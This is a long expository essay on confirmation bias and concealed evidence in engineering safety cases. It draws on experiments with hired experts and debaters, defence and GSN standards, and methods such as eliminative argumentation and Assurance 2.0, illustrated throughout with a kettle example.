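Registration also makes penalties more effective. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to failing to give the FDA certain safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia and accepted a fine of about $243 million. Mie and Rudén know of no comparable penalty for withholding an older pesticide study in the EU. If a company would gain €20 million by hiding a study and had a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed €200 million to make hiding it unprofitable on average. If registration made discovery almost certain, a fine slightly above €20 million would be enough.

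Engineers would find registration harder to apply than drug companies do. A kettle maker could tell its safety reviewer about every formal test of the cut-out before running it, so that the maker couldn't show six passes and hide four failures. But developers also test unfinished designs constantly, and nobody would want to register every attempt. If the maker only had to register formal tests, it could try the cut-out informally first and then register only the tests it expected to pass. To guard against this, the reviewer would also need to read some of the workshop's own test records, and choose them without the maker's help.

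## Unconscious bias or deliberate advocacy

A kettle's safety case looks the same whether its author sincerely dismissed a failed test or hid it, and investigators seldom find emails as revealing as Arconic's. Psychologists and economists have been better able to distinguish unconscious bias from deliberate advocacy, because they can randomly assign people to one side of a dispute and then ask them privately what they believe.

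### What each explanation predicts

An unconsciously biased author believes that the kettle is as safe as she says, so if she is offered a prize for correctly predicting, in private, the result of the next independent test, she will predict a pass. A deliberate advocate is less confident than she claims in her document. The prize gives her a reason to reveal her doubts, provided that her employer never sees the prediction.

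Raising the prize is a less decisive test. A knowing advocate should answer honestly even for a small prize, so a larger one should make little difference to her. But a larger prize might make a sincere author think harder, since some economists expect people to give up convenient beliefs when being wrong costs more.

A fine for omitting results should change what an advocate submits if she is omitting them deliberately and expects to be caught. It should have less effect on an author who sincerely thinks she has left out nothing important. None of the experiments on hired experts, litigants and debaters included a fine for omissions, so they test only the predictions about private beliefs and payment.

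### Experts who thought one side had hired them

In real trials, lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, so a disagreement between two hired experts doesn't show that being hired changed anyone's opinion. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues got around this with an elaborate deception. They gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in assessing whether sex offenders were dangerous. A few weeks later the experts returned to score one set of real case files, the same for everyone, for $400. Before scoring, each met a lawyer who claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence and hinted at more paid work.

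Murrie's team reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) that the 108 experts tended to favour the side they thought they were working for, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average on a psychopathy checklist, where someone scoring 30 or more is usually considered dangerous. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap less than 3% of the time.

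This is strong evidence that being hired by one side affects experts' scores, but it doesn't show that the experts believed the scores they gave. An expert who wanted more work had a reason to please the lawyer. The effect was larger on the more subjective of the two scoring methods, which fits both unconscious bias and deliberate advocacy, because loose rules make it easier to fool oneself or to cheat. When the researchers later showed participants how their scores compared, the participants blamed other people. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. They sound sincere, but an expert who had knowingly adjusted her scores would be unlikely to admit it.

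Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse as if working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly. But when participants listed the evidence they found most compelling, those working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer. The difference was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1, and only just statistically significant. If the difference is real, comparing only the credibility ratings would have missed it.

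All the groups mostly chose evidence against the allegation, with average scores between −0.66 and −0.94. Otzipka and Volbert expected this because German courts require experts to rule out other explanations before they accept an allegation as credible. The rule may have influenced the experts more than their supposed employer did, although the case file could also have contained stronger evidence against the allegation than for it.

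Some experts favour one side before anyone hires them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey of 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was legal. Eighteen would accept death-penalty cases from the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly, on average, than the other groups. Something similar could happen in a company if an engineer who doubts the kettle asks to join another project and leaves the safety case to a colleague who has always sincerely believed the kettle is safe.

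### Predicting a judge's award

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) assigned 98 business students to play opposing sides in a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading it. They earned money or course credit if they came close to the actual award, $30,560.

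In the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, the plaintiffs predicted on average $21,783 more than the defendants. The students stood to earn a reward for accuracy, which they would have given up by exaggerating to strengthen their bargaining position, so most of them probably believed what they wrote.

An earlier version of the experiment provides better evidence that the bias is sincere. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the case, and others afterwards. Participants in either group could have exaggerated on purpose, but the two sides disagreed more when they knew their roles while reading. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people evaluating the information selectively. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication with largely similar results,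 though the effect was about half as large, according to *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021).

In the 1997 experiment, Babcock and her colleagues asked another 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award. The gap fell to $4,676, and 96% of these pairs settled out of court, compared with 65% of the others. Students who were knowingly exaggerating would already have known the weaknesses, so this also suggests that the bias was sincere. The instructions warned students that judges' awards are often worse than they expect, and some may simply have adjusted their predictions in response. But in earlier work, Babcock and colleagues had found that telling people about the bias did not reduce it. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

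### Debaters assigned a side by chance

Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters at four international competitions. Organisers announced a motion, randomly assigned each team to support or oppose it, and gave everyone 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement was true. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, for example, the statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought Europe's passport-free area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

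The debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. This measured their confidence in the position, not in their own speaking. They knew that sides were assigned at random, so they had no reason to think their side was more likely to be right because they had been assigned to it.

| Average gap between the two sides, in percentage points | Belief in facts that helped one side | Confidence in one side's position |
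|---|---|---|
| Before the debate, all competitions | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Before the debate, with a €5 prize for accuracy | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Before the debate, with a €50 prize | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| After the debate | 5.1 | 7.9 |

Fifteen minutes of preparation made the two sides disagree about facts, even though exaggerating in the survey could not help anyone win the debate. The larger prize did not reduce this disagreement. It may have reduced the gap in confidence, but the fall from 9.0 to 5.0 was not statistically significant.

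The prizes were a weaker incentive than they appear. The chance of winning one was 1 minus the square of the error, where the error is the difference between the estimate and the truth (1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false). If a debater privately believes that the probability is p but reports r, her chance of winning falls on average by

(r − p)²

Someone who thinks a statement is 50% likely but reports 57% therefore loses about 0.5% of the prize, or 25 cents out of €50, and only if the organisers happen to choose that question for payment. The experiment shows that people keep small distortions when these cost them almost nothing, but a safety engineer who could go to prison for a false statement has much more reason to check her beliefs.

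The gap in factual beliefs was less than half as large among debaters with more years of practice as among the others, but the gap in confidence was just as large. Judges at the competitions predicted the bias well and even overestimated it for factual beliefs. People who understand a bias in general may still have it themselves.

### Judging other people's arguments

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people argue this way because human reasoning developed mainly to help them persuade one another and decide whom to believe. In their view, it helps people to look for reasons on their own side when they make an argument, and to be more demanding when they listen to one, so that others can't easily mislead them. A group can then reach a good conclusion even if every member argues one-sidedly, as long as its members disagree at the start and want the right answer. If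 this is right, a company doesn't need to eliminate bias in the person who writes a safety case, because a reviewer who disagrees with her should find what she missed.

There are good reasons to doubt that people judge others' arguments so well. Given what Edwards found about agreeable arguments, a reviewer who already thinks the kettle is safe may be as lenient towards the argument as its author is. An hour of debate also hardly changed the gaps between the two sides, although the debaters could name more opposing arguments afterwards (3.5 on average, up from 2.8).

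Mercier and Sperber could reply that the debaters were trying to win, not to find the truth. In support of this, participants' factual beliefs leaned 4.6 points towards their own politics before the debates, but only 1.4 points afterwards. The debates seem to have made them less biased on questions where they didn't have a side to defend. It is therefore important that a safety reviewer has no stake in the author's conclusion.

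The theory's account of how reasoning developed is harder to test. Mercier and Sperber treat self-persuasion as a by-product of looking for arguments to persuade others. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers propose instead that people deceive themselves because those who believe their own claims show fewer signs of lying. Schwardmann and colleagues say their experiment cannot distinguish between these accounts.

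### How advocacy becomes belief

On both accounts, an author can start as an advocate and come to believe that the system is safe. The debaters prepared, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This imbalance statistically accounted for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. The debaters had looked harder for arguments on their own side and then failed to allow for this when they judged which side was stronger. A kettle engineer who spends months collecting reasons to trust the cut-out could make the same mistake, even if she started only because her manager told her to.

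Money can have a similar effect. In one experiment that Schwardmann and colleagues review, some financial advisers earned a commission for recommending a certain asset. When they later chose for themselves, they were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it than advisers who had earned no commission. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) summarises other laboratory work in which people became more confident of their performance on an intellectual test when they learned they could make money by persuading others of it. Their confidence then made them more persuasive. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to how convinced an author seems.

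A 1959 experiment suggests that open pressure from an employer may leave an engineer's private doubts intact. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith got students to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students who received $1 for this later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than students who had received nothing. Those who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so these students had less need to believe what they had said. This is weak evidence, because the comparison included only 40 people.

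A safety case can also involve both concealment and sincere belief. A test engineer might hide the kettle's failed tests from a colleague, who then writes the safety case in good faith. Or one person may believe that a failure was a fluke and still hide it because she expects the regulator to disagree. Arconic could have sincerely believed its explanation that its failed fire test was a rogue result and still have deliberately kept the test secret.

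### Matching the remedy to the cause

Someone who knows why evidence is missing can choose a better remedy:

| What the author did | Asking her to list weaknesses | Giving reviewers the raw data | Penalising omitted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looked for the danger | May help | Helps only if the data happen to show it | Little help |
| Saw a failed test and sincerely dismissed it | May help | Helps | Helps if she must submit every result |
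| Saw a failed test and hid it | Little help | Helps if the data are complete | Helps if she is likely to be caught |

Techniques that prompt reflection depend on the author's cooperation. An engineer who is hiding a dangerous cut-out can fill her list of weaknesses with trivial ones, such as the length of the cord. These techniques don't always help sincere people either. Otzipka and Volbert gave about half their participants a structured method for comparing competing explanations, and it did not significantly change which evidence they emphasised.

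Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 safety cases each omit a serious test failure, and that 70 of the authors are sincere and 30 are hiding it. If asking authors to list weaknesses leads 40% of the sincere ones to add the failure, it corrects 28 cases. If reviewers with access to the test records find half the failures, whatever the authors' motives, they correct 50. Using both methods would correct 64, because the reviewers would find half of the 72 failures that the authors left out. But if nobody had tested for the danger, the records might contain no sign of it, and asking authors to list weaknesses would be the better remedy.

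Penalties can also work without anyone proving a motive. If the rule is to submit every formal test, a sincere author can obey it even when she is wrong about what a result means. A rule to submit "relevant" results, like the one the pesticide companies said they had followed, relies on judgment that may be biased. Penalties for omitting results could encourage a company to run fewer tests, since it can't be fined for hiding a failure it never discovered. The regulator would therefore have to require some of the tests itself.

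## Standards that require authors to look for counter-evidence

Defenders of safety cases often reply to Leveson that good practice already requires authors to look for evidence against their own claims. One way to test this is to read the standards that British engineers use, such as Defence Standard 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence can write into its contracts, and the standard that defines GSN. The ministry requires contractors to do work that could reveal counter-evidence, but it doesn't specify how hard they must look. The GSN standard gives authors a way to draw objections but only recommends that they think of some.

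### How the defence standard changed

Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes the version of 00-56 that the ministry released in January 2005. The ministry stopped prescribing specific processes and instead asked suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases. This gave developers the freedom that Leveson objects to, so it matters how the ministry asked them to handle counter-evidence.

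The next version, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), does not use the word "counter-evidence" in its mandatory part. It does set a related duty: contractors had to analyse data from the system's use to confirm the safety case and, if appropriate, strengthen it. If the data might refute the safety case, they had to find out the truth and fix any problem. An engineer following this wording would search the fault reports for support and deal with any contrary evidence that turned up.

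The word had entered the mandatory part by the time of the current version, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). The ministry defines counter-evidence as evidence with the potential to refute specific safety claims. It requires contractors to:

- carry out engineering work that is "capable of detecting counter-evidence";
- name, in their safety management plan, the most effective methods for showing that the system meets its requirements "or providing counter-evidence";
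- write their safety case reports so that a reader could, in principle, trace any counter-evidence that somebody has identified.

The ministry also changed "should" to "shall" throughout the 2023 version, to avoid what it called commercial ambiguity. It missed at least one "should", so contractors are still advised rather than required to highlight any safety requirements that they have not shown the system to meet.

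Both versions give the contractor the same main task, which is to provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe. Leveson objects to giving engineers that goal at all, and the new clauses keep it while adding a second task.

### How hard a contractor has to look

Almost any real test can detect counter-evidence. Suppose a kettle's cut-out always works when the kettle is new but fails in 2% of boil-dry trials once the kettle is full of limescale. Trials of new kettles would never reveal this fault. Ten trials of old kettles would reveal it with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and 150 trials with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. Both sets of trials on old kettles could find the fault, but only the 150 would give a reader much reason to be reassured if they found nothing.

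In a note to the clause, the ministry says the work should be rigorous enough to generate counter-evidence when the design doesn't meet a safety requirement, not merely capable of generating it. The ministry is right to ask for this, because a passed test is informative only if an unsafe system would probably have failed it. But the ministry doesn't give a figure for that probability, so it and the contractor have to settle on one for each project.

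The counter-evidence clauses also don't tell a contractor what to do if it finds none. Another clause partly fills this gap by requiring the contractor to justify its methods for analysing hazards and safety. A contractor that tested only new kettles would have to explain why. But it would not have to estimate how likely its tests were to find a fault, and without that estimate a reader can't tell how strongly the lack of counter-evidence supports the safety argument.

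Contractors may use Leveson's method, STPA, to look for hazards, and the ministry explains how to adapt the clauses to it. The ministry also requires them to consider harm from functions that are working normally. The Nimrod engineers overlooked this danger if the aircraft's fuel valve was working as designed, which is quite possible. The written rules therefore already allow engineers to combine STPA with a safety argument, as Rae hoped they would.

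### Who is bound and who checks

The standard binds a contractor only if it is in the contract. Even then, the Ministry of Defence can remove clauses that don't fit the project, and contractors can propose removals for the ministry to approve. In its guidance in Part 2, the ministry says the clauses on safety management should always apply. The clauses on safety engineering, which include the duty to do work capable of detecting counter-evidence, depend on what the contract covers and apply to projects that involve design and development.

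The table compares these duties with those in version 3 of the GSN standard, which ACWG published in 2021.

| | Defence standard, 2007 | Defence standard, 2023 | GSN standard, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for counter-evidence | Analyse data from use | Do engineering work capable of detecting it | Recommended: question the argument while writing it |
| Answering it | Investigate data that may refute the safety case, and fix confirmed problems | Where evidence falls short, justify operating the system and say how to reduce the remaining risk | Consider how a defeated claim affects the rest of the argument |
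| Showing it to a reviewer | Promptly tell the ministry about issues from use that affect safety | Make it traceable from the safety case report | Optional: keep it in the final diagram or elsewhere |
| Binding? | If in the contract | If in the contract and not removed | Notation rules for GSN users; the advice on challenges is guidance |

Under the 2023 standard, the contractor's own safety auditors must be independent of the areas they audit. The ministry may also have an independent safety auditor, who is entitled to reasonable access to the contractor's safety information. That auditor's job includes judging whether the results are correct, as well as whether the contractor followed its plan. The auditor could therefore object that trials of new kettles were unlikely to find the fault.

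It is less certain how much the ministry itself sees. The ministry notes that the contractor might not have to deliver the safety case, so it might have only the report and would have to ask for the counter-evidence the report refers to. This trail is useful to a suspicious reader, but it would not have helped the Nimrod team, who failed to read carefully even the reports they had.

An older version of the ministry's guidance, which GlobalSpec reproduces, called acceptance of the safety case the "ultimate test" of whether the evidence was adequate. The Nimrod's safety case would have passed that test because the people responsible for it approved it.

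### Drawing a challenge in GSN

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's slides *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) link the notation for challenges to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. Authors could previously attach a "problem" symbol to a claim, but it looked like an ordinary claim in a different colour. They can now challenge any part of the diagram, including the arrows between a claim and its support.

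Take the kettle's safety argument. Goal 1, that the kettle is acceptably safe, rests on Goal 2 about electric shock and Goal 3 about fire from boiling dry. Suppose an engineer tests 20 old kettles and three cut-outs fail. She would change the diagram as follows:

1. She draws a circle for the test report, as she would for any other evidence.
2. She draws a dashed arrow from the circle to Goal 3, to show that the report challenges it.
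3. She puts a cross through Goal 3, to show that the challenge has defeated it.
4. She considers Goal 1 and puts a cross through that too, because good insulation doesn't make up for a risk of fire.

ACWG leaves the fourth step, deciding whether the cross moves up the diagram, to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons in the accompanying text. In its example, a top claim rests on evidence about the product, how engineers developed it and its record in use. ACWG says the top claim may still stand, with weaker support, if somebody defeats the claim about the product's record in use.

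This can be reasonable, depending on why the claim failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with even odds that the product is safe, and that each of the three kinds of evidence independently multiplies the odds by five, making them 125 to 1. If the record in use is unavailable, the odds fall to 25 to 1, or about 96%. If the record exists but is bad, it might divide those odds by ten, leaving them at 2.5 to 1, or about 71%. The cross looks the same in both cases, but an author who treats bad evidence as merely missing will be too confident.

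Hobbs complained that an author using the older notation could colour a claim yellow but couldn't work out the effect on the rest of the argument. That complaint therefore still partly applies to the new notation, but the new notation is an improvement because it shows a reviewer what the counter-evidence is and exactly which part of the argument it threatens.

The author also has to point the challenge at the right part of the argument. Suppose the original report of the boil-dry trials is accurate but covers only new kettles. The weak point is the step from the report to Goal 3, so the dashed arrow should point at the line joining them. ACWG warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge the evidence itself in such cases. The author could then answer the challenge by showing that the report is accurate, even though it still covers only new kettles.

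### Objections that are easy to answer

An author can challenge a challenge, which is necessary because some objections are wrong. For example, if the three failed kettles had been dropped before the test, she could draw another dashed arrow to the challenge, cross the challenge out and remove the cross from Goal 3. But a biased author can use the same method to record an excuse. The Deepwater Horizon crew could have drawn the "bladder effect" as an answer to their failed pressure test.

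Critics such as Leveson could reply that authors can easily satisfy a duty to look for objections by raising weak ones. A kettle maker might ask whether the thermometer in its trials was accurate, produce a calibration certificate and cross out the objection. A page of such objections would make the safety case look as though it had survived severe criticism. ACWG says that authors can keep answered challenges in the final diagram "to add strength", which makes sense only if the challenges were serious.

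Who chooses the objections makes a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maker of a safe kettle can convincingly answer each objection from a demanding outsider 95% of the time, and the maker of an unsafe one 60% of the time. If the answers are independent, convincing answers to five objections multiply the odds of safety by

(0.95 / 0.60)⁵ ≈ 10

If a system's makers choose the objections themselves, they might be able to answer each one 100% of the time when the system is safe and 98% of the time when it isn't. Five answers then multiply the odds that the system is safe by only (1 / 0.98)⁵, or about 1.1. Such a safety case provides almost no evidence of safety, even though all five answers are correct.

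The defence standard makes it harder for a contractor to address only weak objections, because the ministry defines counter-evidence as evidence rather than objections. The contractor can't replace a failed test with an easy question. But it can still choose tests that the system is likely to pass, unless the ministry or an auditor insists on better ones.

GSN could also help an outsider. ACWG suggests that reviewers can record their own challenges in a separate diagram, which auditors, customers, users or regulators might need, but it doesn't require one. In the simplest approach it describes, authors question themselves as they write and don't have to draw the questions. Authors may also remove answered challenges from the final diagram and keep them elsewhere. So a reader who sees a diagram with no challenges can't tell whether the author answered every objection, found none or never looked.

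### Whether the rules change behaviour

The rules state what authors are supposed to do, but the evidence already described only hints at what they actually do. Many of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed used defeaters, while Gohar and colleagues often found none in published safety arguments. Neither study checked whether contractors had followed a particular clause, and a published example may have been written without a contract.

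A researcher could compare safety case reports that contractors wrote under the 2007 and 2023 versions of the defence standard by checking whether the reports include the contractors' failed tests. This would be more reliable than counting mentions of counter-evidence, since contractors may have started using that term for failed tests that they were already reporting. An auditor could pick 30 failed tests at random from a contractor's records and check whether a reader could trace each one from the safety case report. If the contractor had left out one failure in ten, the auditor would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of finding at least one omission.

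The auditor would need to choose from the original test records. Contractors must keep information "pertinent to safety" for the safety case, but they could misjudge what is pertinent, just as the pesticide companies may have misjudged what was relevant. The auditor could also check tests that found nothing, to see how many had a realistic chance of finding a fault.

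## Confidence arguments and recorded doubts

The defence and GSN standards mostly let authors choose which objections to answer. Researchers have proposed more systematic methods, in which an author must explain why readers should trust each part of a safety argument, or list the reasons to doubt it. Consider Hobbs's company again, which cites complete and accurate training records to show that its programmers are competent, although the course was old, had a new teacher and mostly covered a different programming language. Suppose these programmers wrote the software that switches off an electric kettle when it boils dry, and checked one another's code.

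### A separate argument about confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed splitting a safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards. The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the safety argument. They thought that mixing the two produced long, rambling arguments in which weaknesses were easy to overlook.

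In the kettle's safety argument, the claim might be that the software always switches off a dry kettle, and the evidence might be a report of the code checks. The programmers' competence belongs in the confidence argument, as a reason to trust the report, because it is not a property of the kettle.

The two arguments meet at assurance claim points, which the author draws as small black rectangles on the lines of the GSN diagram. Each marks something that the safety argument takes for granted:

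- Between a claim and its sub-claims, the author assumes that the sub-claims are enough. Is the kettle safe if it controls shock and fire?
- Between a claim and background information, she assumes that the information is right. Is the hazard log complete?
- Between a claim and evidence, she assumes that the evidence is good enough. Can a reader rely on the report of the code checks?

At each point, the author gives grounds for the assumption and identifies the assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence. She then argues that the remaining gaps are acceptable.

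Hawkins and colleagues ask separately whether evidence is trustworthy and whether it is appropriate, because trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. The training records are trustworthy, but an author who checked only that would miss the problem. Asking whether the records are appropriate evidence of the programmers' competence should lead her to look at what the course covered. She would then find an assurance deficit, because nobody knows whether the programmers can write safe code in the kettle's language. The company could test the programmers, get outsiders to test the software, or add a mechanical cut-out that works without software.

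Recording deficits is useful against confirmation bias because a deficit shows where counter-evidence might be. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the search for counter-evidence has no limits without such a guide.

But their rule for accepting a deficit is lenient. The author can show either that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist or that the safety argument doesn't depend much on the gap. In their insulin pump example, one deficit is that a patient might alter the pump. They argue that counter-evidence is unlikely because patients are generally responsible and nobody has reported tampering. Unless somebody looked for tampering, this is the argument from ignorance that Greenwell and colleagues had listed as a fallacy. Hawkins and colleagues also give a better reason, that the pump's own checks would probably detect an alteration. But a biased kettle author could accept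 a doubt about the programming language just by writing that no programmer has complained about it.

Large safety arguments may also have too many claim points to cover, in which case Hawkins and colleagues would give priority to those that matter most for reducing risk. The argument's author will usually decide which these are. Hawkins and colleagues report from preliminary experience that the method makes safety arguments clearer and shorter, but they did not test whether it makes authors less biased.

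### Eliminating doubts one at a time

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, start from the doubts instead. They take from Francis Bacon the principle that people should become more confident in a claim as they identify reasons to doubt it and rule them out. They write the step from evidence E to claim C as

if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

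where R, S and T are defeaters. The dots matter because nobody can list every defeater, just as nobody can list every hazard. This approach later became known as eliminative argumentation.

A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but gives a reason why the claim might still be false. An author might raise these five doubts about the programmers:

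| The programmers are competent unless… | Kind of defeater | What the author found |
|---|---|---|
| their recent code contains many serious errors | Rebutting | Nobody has checked |
| some of them signed in for absent colleagues | Undermining | Eliminated: the teacher confirmed who was there |
| the new teacher taught badly | Undercutting | Eliminated: an experienced teacher watched and approved |
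| they have forgotten the course | Undercutting | Eliminated: they all passed a quiz on it last month |
| the course did not teach them the kettle's language | Undercutting | Not eliminated: it was mostly about another language |

Goodenough and colleagues propose measuring confidence by how many defeaters people have identified and eliminated. If an author has eliminated three of five defeaters, a reader may be tempted to read that as 60% confidence.

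An author who wanted a better score could add five easy doubts, such as whether the company had misspelled the programmers' names or confused them with another department, and eliminate them all in an afternoon. She would then have eliminated eight of ten doubts, or 80%. With k easy doubts, the score becomes (3 + k) / (5 + k), so adding 15 would raise it to 90%.

Resolving the easy doubts would not make the programmers more competent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that their code is full of serious errors, a 40% chance that they never learned the kettle's programming language properly, and a 0.1% chance that each of the five easy doubts is justified. If these are all independent, the chance that none of the doubts is justified is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.999⁵, or 47.8%. Resolving the easy doubts raises it to 0.8 × 0.6, or 48.0%.

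Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, explains that the philosopher L. J. Cohen originally defined the measure differently, ranking the tests in a field by how likely each was to prove a hypothesis wrong. Each test also varied the conditions varied in all earlier tests, and a hypothesis was graded by the last test it passed. One of Cohen's examples was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch varied the shape and smell of a food source, as well as its colour, to rule out other explanations for how the bees found it again. Repeating a test could expose an earlier mistake but could never raise the grade.

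Padding the list would not raise the grade in Cohen's version. If the doubt about the language comes first on the list, the claim about the programmers fails the first test and gets zero out of five. Adding easy doubts at the bottom changes that to zero out of ten. Cohen had considered counting tests and rejected the idea, partly because one test can provide more support than several others. He also insisted that his grades were only rankings, so averaging a grade for the programmers with a grade for the kettle's insulation would make no sense. Graydon recommends giving the newer measure another name and studying whether it is valid.

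But somebody still has to rank the doubts, and a biased author could put the question about the language near the bottom. Cohen assumed that each field had an established list. If the software industry agreed on a standard list of doubts about training, the author couldn't omit or move that question. Such a list would protect against bias better than any way of counting doubts the author chose herself.

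Hobbs and his colleagues at QNX adopted eliminative argumentation because it changes the author's daily task. She looks for reasons why the claim might be false, and a table like the one above shows readers which of them remain. But Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt", and doubt can also be absent because nobody looked for it. He says in his slides that an eliminative argument identifies all sources of doubt, although he and his colleagues had admitted three years earlier that nobody can identify them all.

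### Testing a claim against its opposite

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call confirmation bias a natural concern because authors are building a case to support the system. They consider review by competent outsiders a good defence, but say it usually happens only occasionally and late, so they want authors to counter the bias at every step.

When an author offers evidence for a claim, they ask her to consider the counterclaim too. For the kettle, the counterclaim is that the programmers are not competent. She then compares how likely the evidence would be in each case, using what philosophers call a confirmation measure. A popular one is

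(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where e is the evidence and c the claim. It is positive if the evidence supports the claim, near zero if the evidence is weak and negative if it is counter-evidence. If 95% of competent teams have complete training records, and so do 90% of incompetent ones, the measure is 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03. The records are almost worthless, even though they are accurate. If 90% of competent teams would pass a practical test in the kettle's language and only 20% of incompetent ones would, passing the test scores 0.7 / 1.1, or about 0.64.

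The measure contains the same information as Nickerson's likelihood ratio, on a scale from −1 to 1. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" and "high" to numbers. A biased author could still overrate the evidence, but she would have to claim that incompetent teams seldom keep complete records, which a reviewer could easily dispute.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step from sub-claims to a claim to be deductive where possible, so that the claim must be true if the sub-claims are. "The programmers attended the course" does not imply "the programmers are competent", so the author would have to add a statement such as "everyone who attends this course can write safe code in the kettle's language". Writing this statement down makes it obvious that it is doubtful and needs its own evidence.

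The same strictness exposes selective reporting. In one of their examples, an author claims that a system passed a certain number of tests. They point out that almost any system will do this eventually if failures are ignored, so they change the claim to say that the system passed that many tests in succession, with no other failures. A manufacturer whose kettle passed six tests and failed four could truthfully make the original claim but not the revised one.

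Some doubts will always remain. Bloomfield and Rushby accept these residual doubts if the author knows about them, has examined them and has consciously decided what to do about each. They allow no credible doubt that would change the conclusion. An author could still decide that programming languages are all much alike and that the course was good enough, but her decision would at least be on record, where somebody who knew both languages could challenge it.

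Their strongest protection is the counter-case, in which a separate team could argue that the top claim is false. That team needs only one strong reason, while the author must answer every strong reason against the claim. The team could read the kettle programmers' bug reports or give the programmers a practical test, without asking the author which doubts she considers important.

A completely independent team might raise irrelevant objections, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting the counter-case from the original case. The counter-case turns the doubts that the author has answered into claims and treats her claims as sources of doubt. This keeps both teams on the same subject, but it gives the second team the author's view of the system. If she left the falling lid out of the hazard log, that team might well overlook it too. A company could avoid this by having the second team list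 hazards before reading the safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby had used these ideas in training and research projects "with some success", but said they still had to evaluate counter-cases. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) later described how an author can develop a doubt into a small argument that confirms or refutes it, and keep that argument on file to help future developers and assessors.

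### Calculating confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain why engineers might want to express confidence as a number. Testing alone can't show that a critical aircraft system is reliable enough, because even with 1,000 copies running, the tests would take well over 100 years. Engineers therefore combine testing with prior confidence that the system has few or no critical faults. If a biased safety case has inflated that confidence, the final estimate of reliability will be too high.

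Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve ways of calculating confidence for NASA. They repeated the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the evidence to see whether the answers still made sense. They found that nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible answers in some cases.

In one technique, an analyst divides her judgement of each piece of evidence into sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A formula then combines the judgements. Graydon and Holloway applied the technique to a system with 21 hazards. Mathematical proofs showed that 20 of the hazards had been eliminated, and a fault tree and tests supported the claim about the last one. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that engineers had entered the wrong assumptions into one of the proofs, so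 that it no longer showed what it should.

| Evidence | Sufficiency with a good proof | Sufficiency with the bad proof |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs for 19 hazards | 0.800 each | 0.800 each |
| Proof for the 20th hazard | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| Fault tree and tests for the 21st hazard | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| Average, used for the whole system | 0.801 | 0.765 |

With the bad proof, the average is

(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.765

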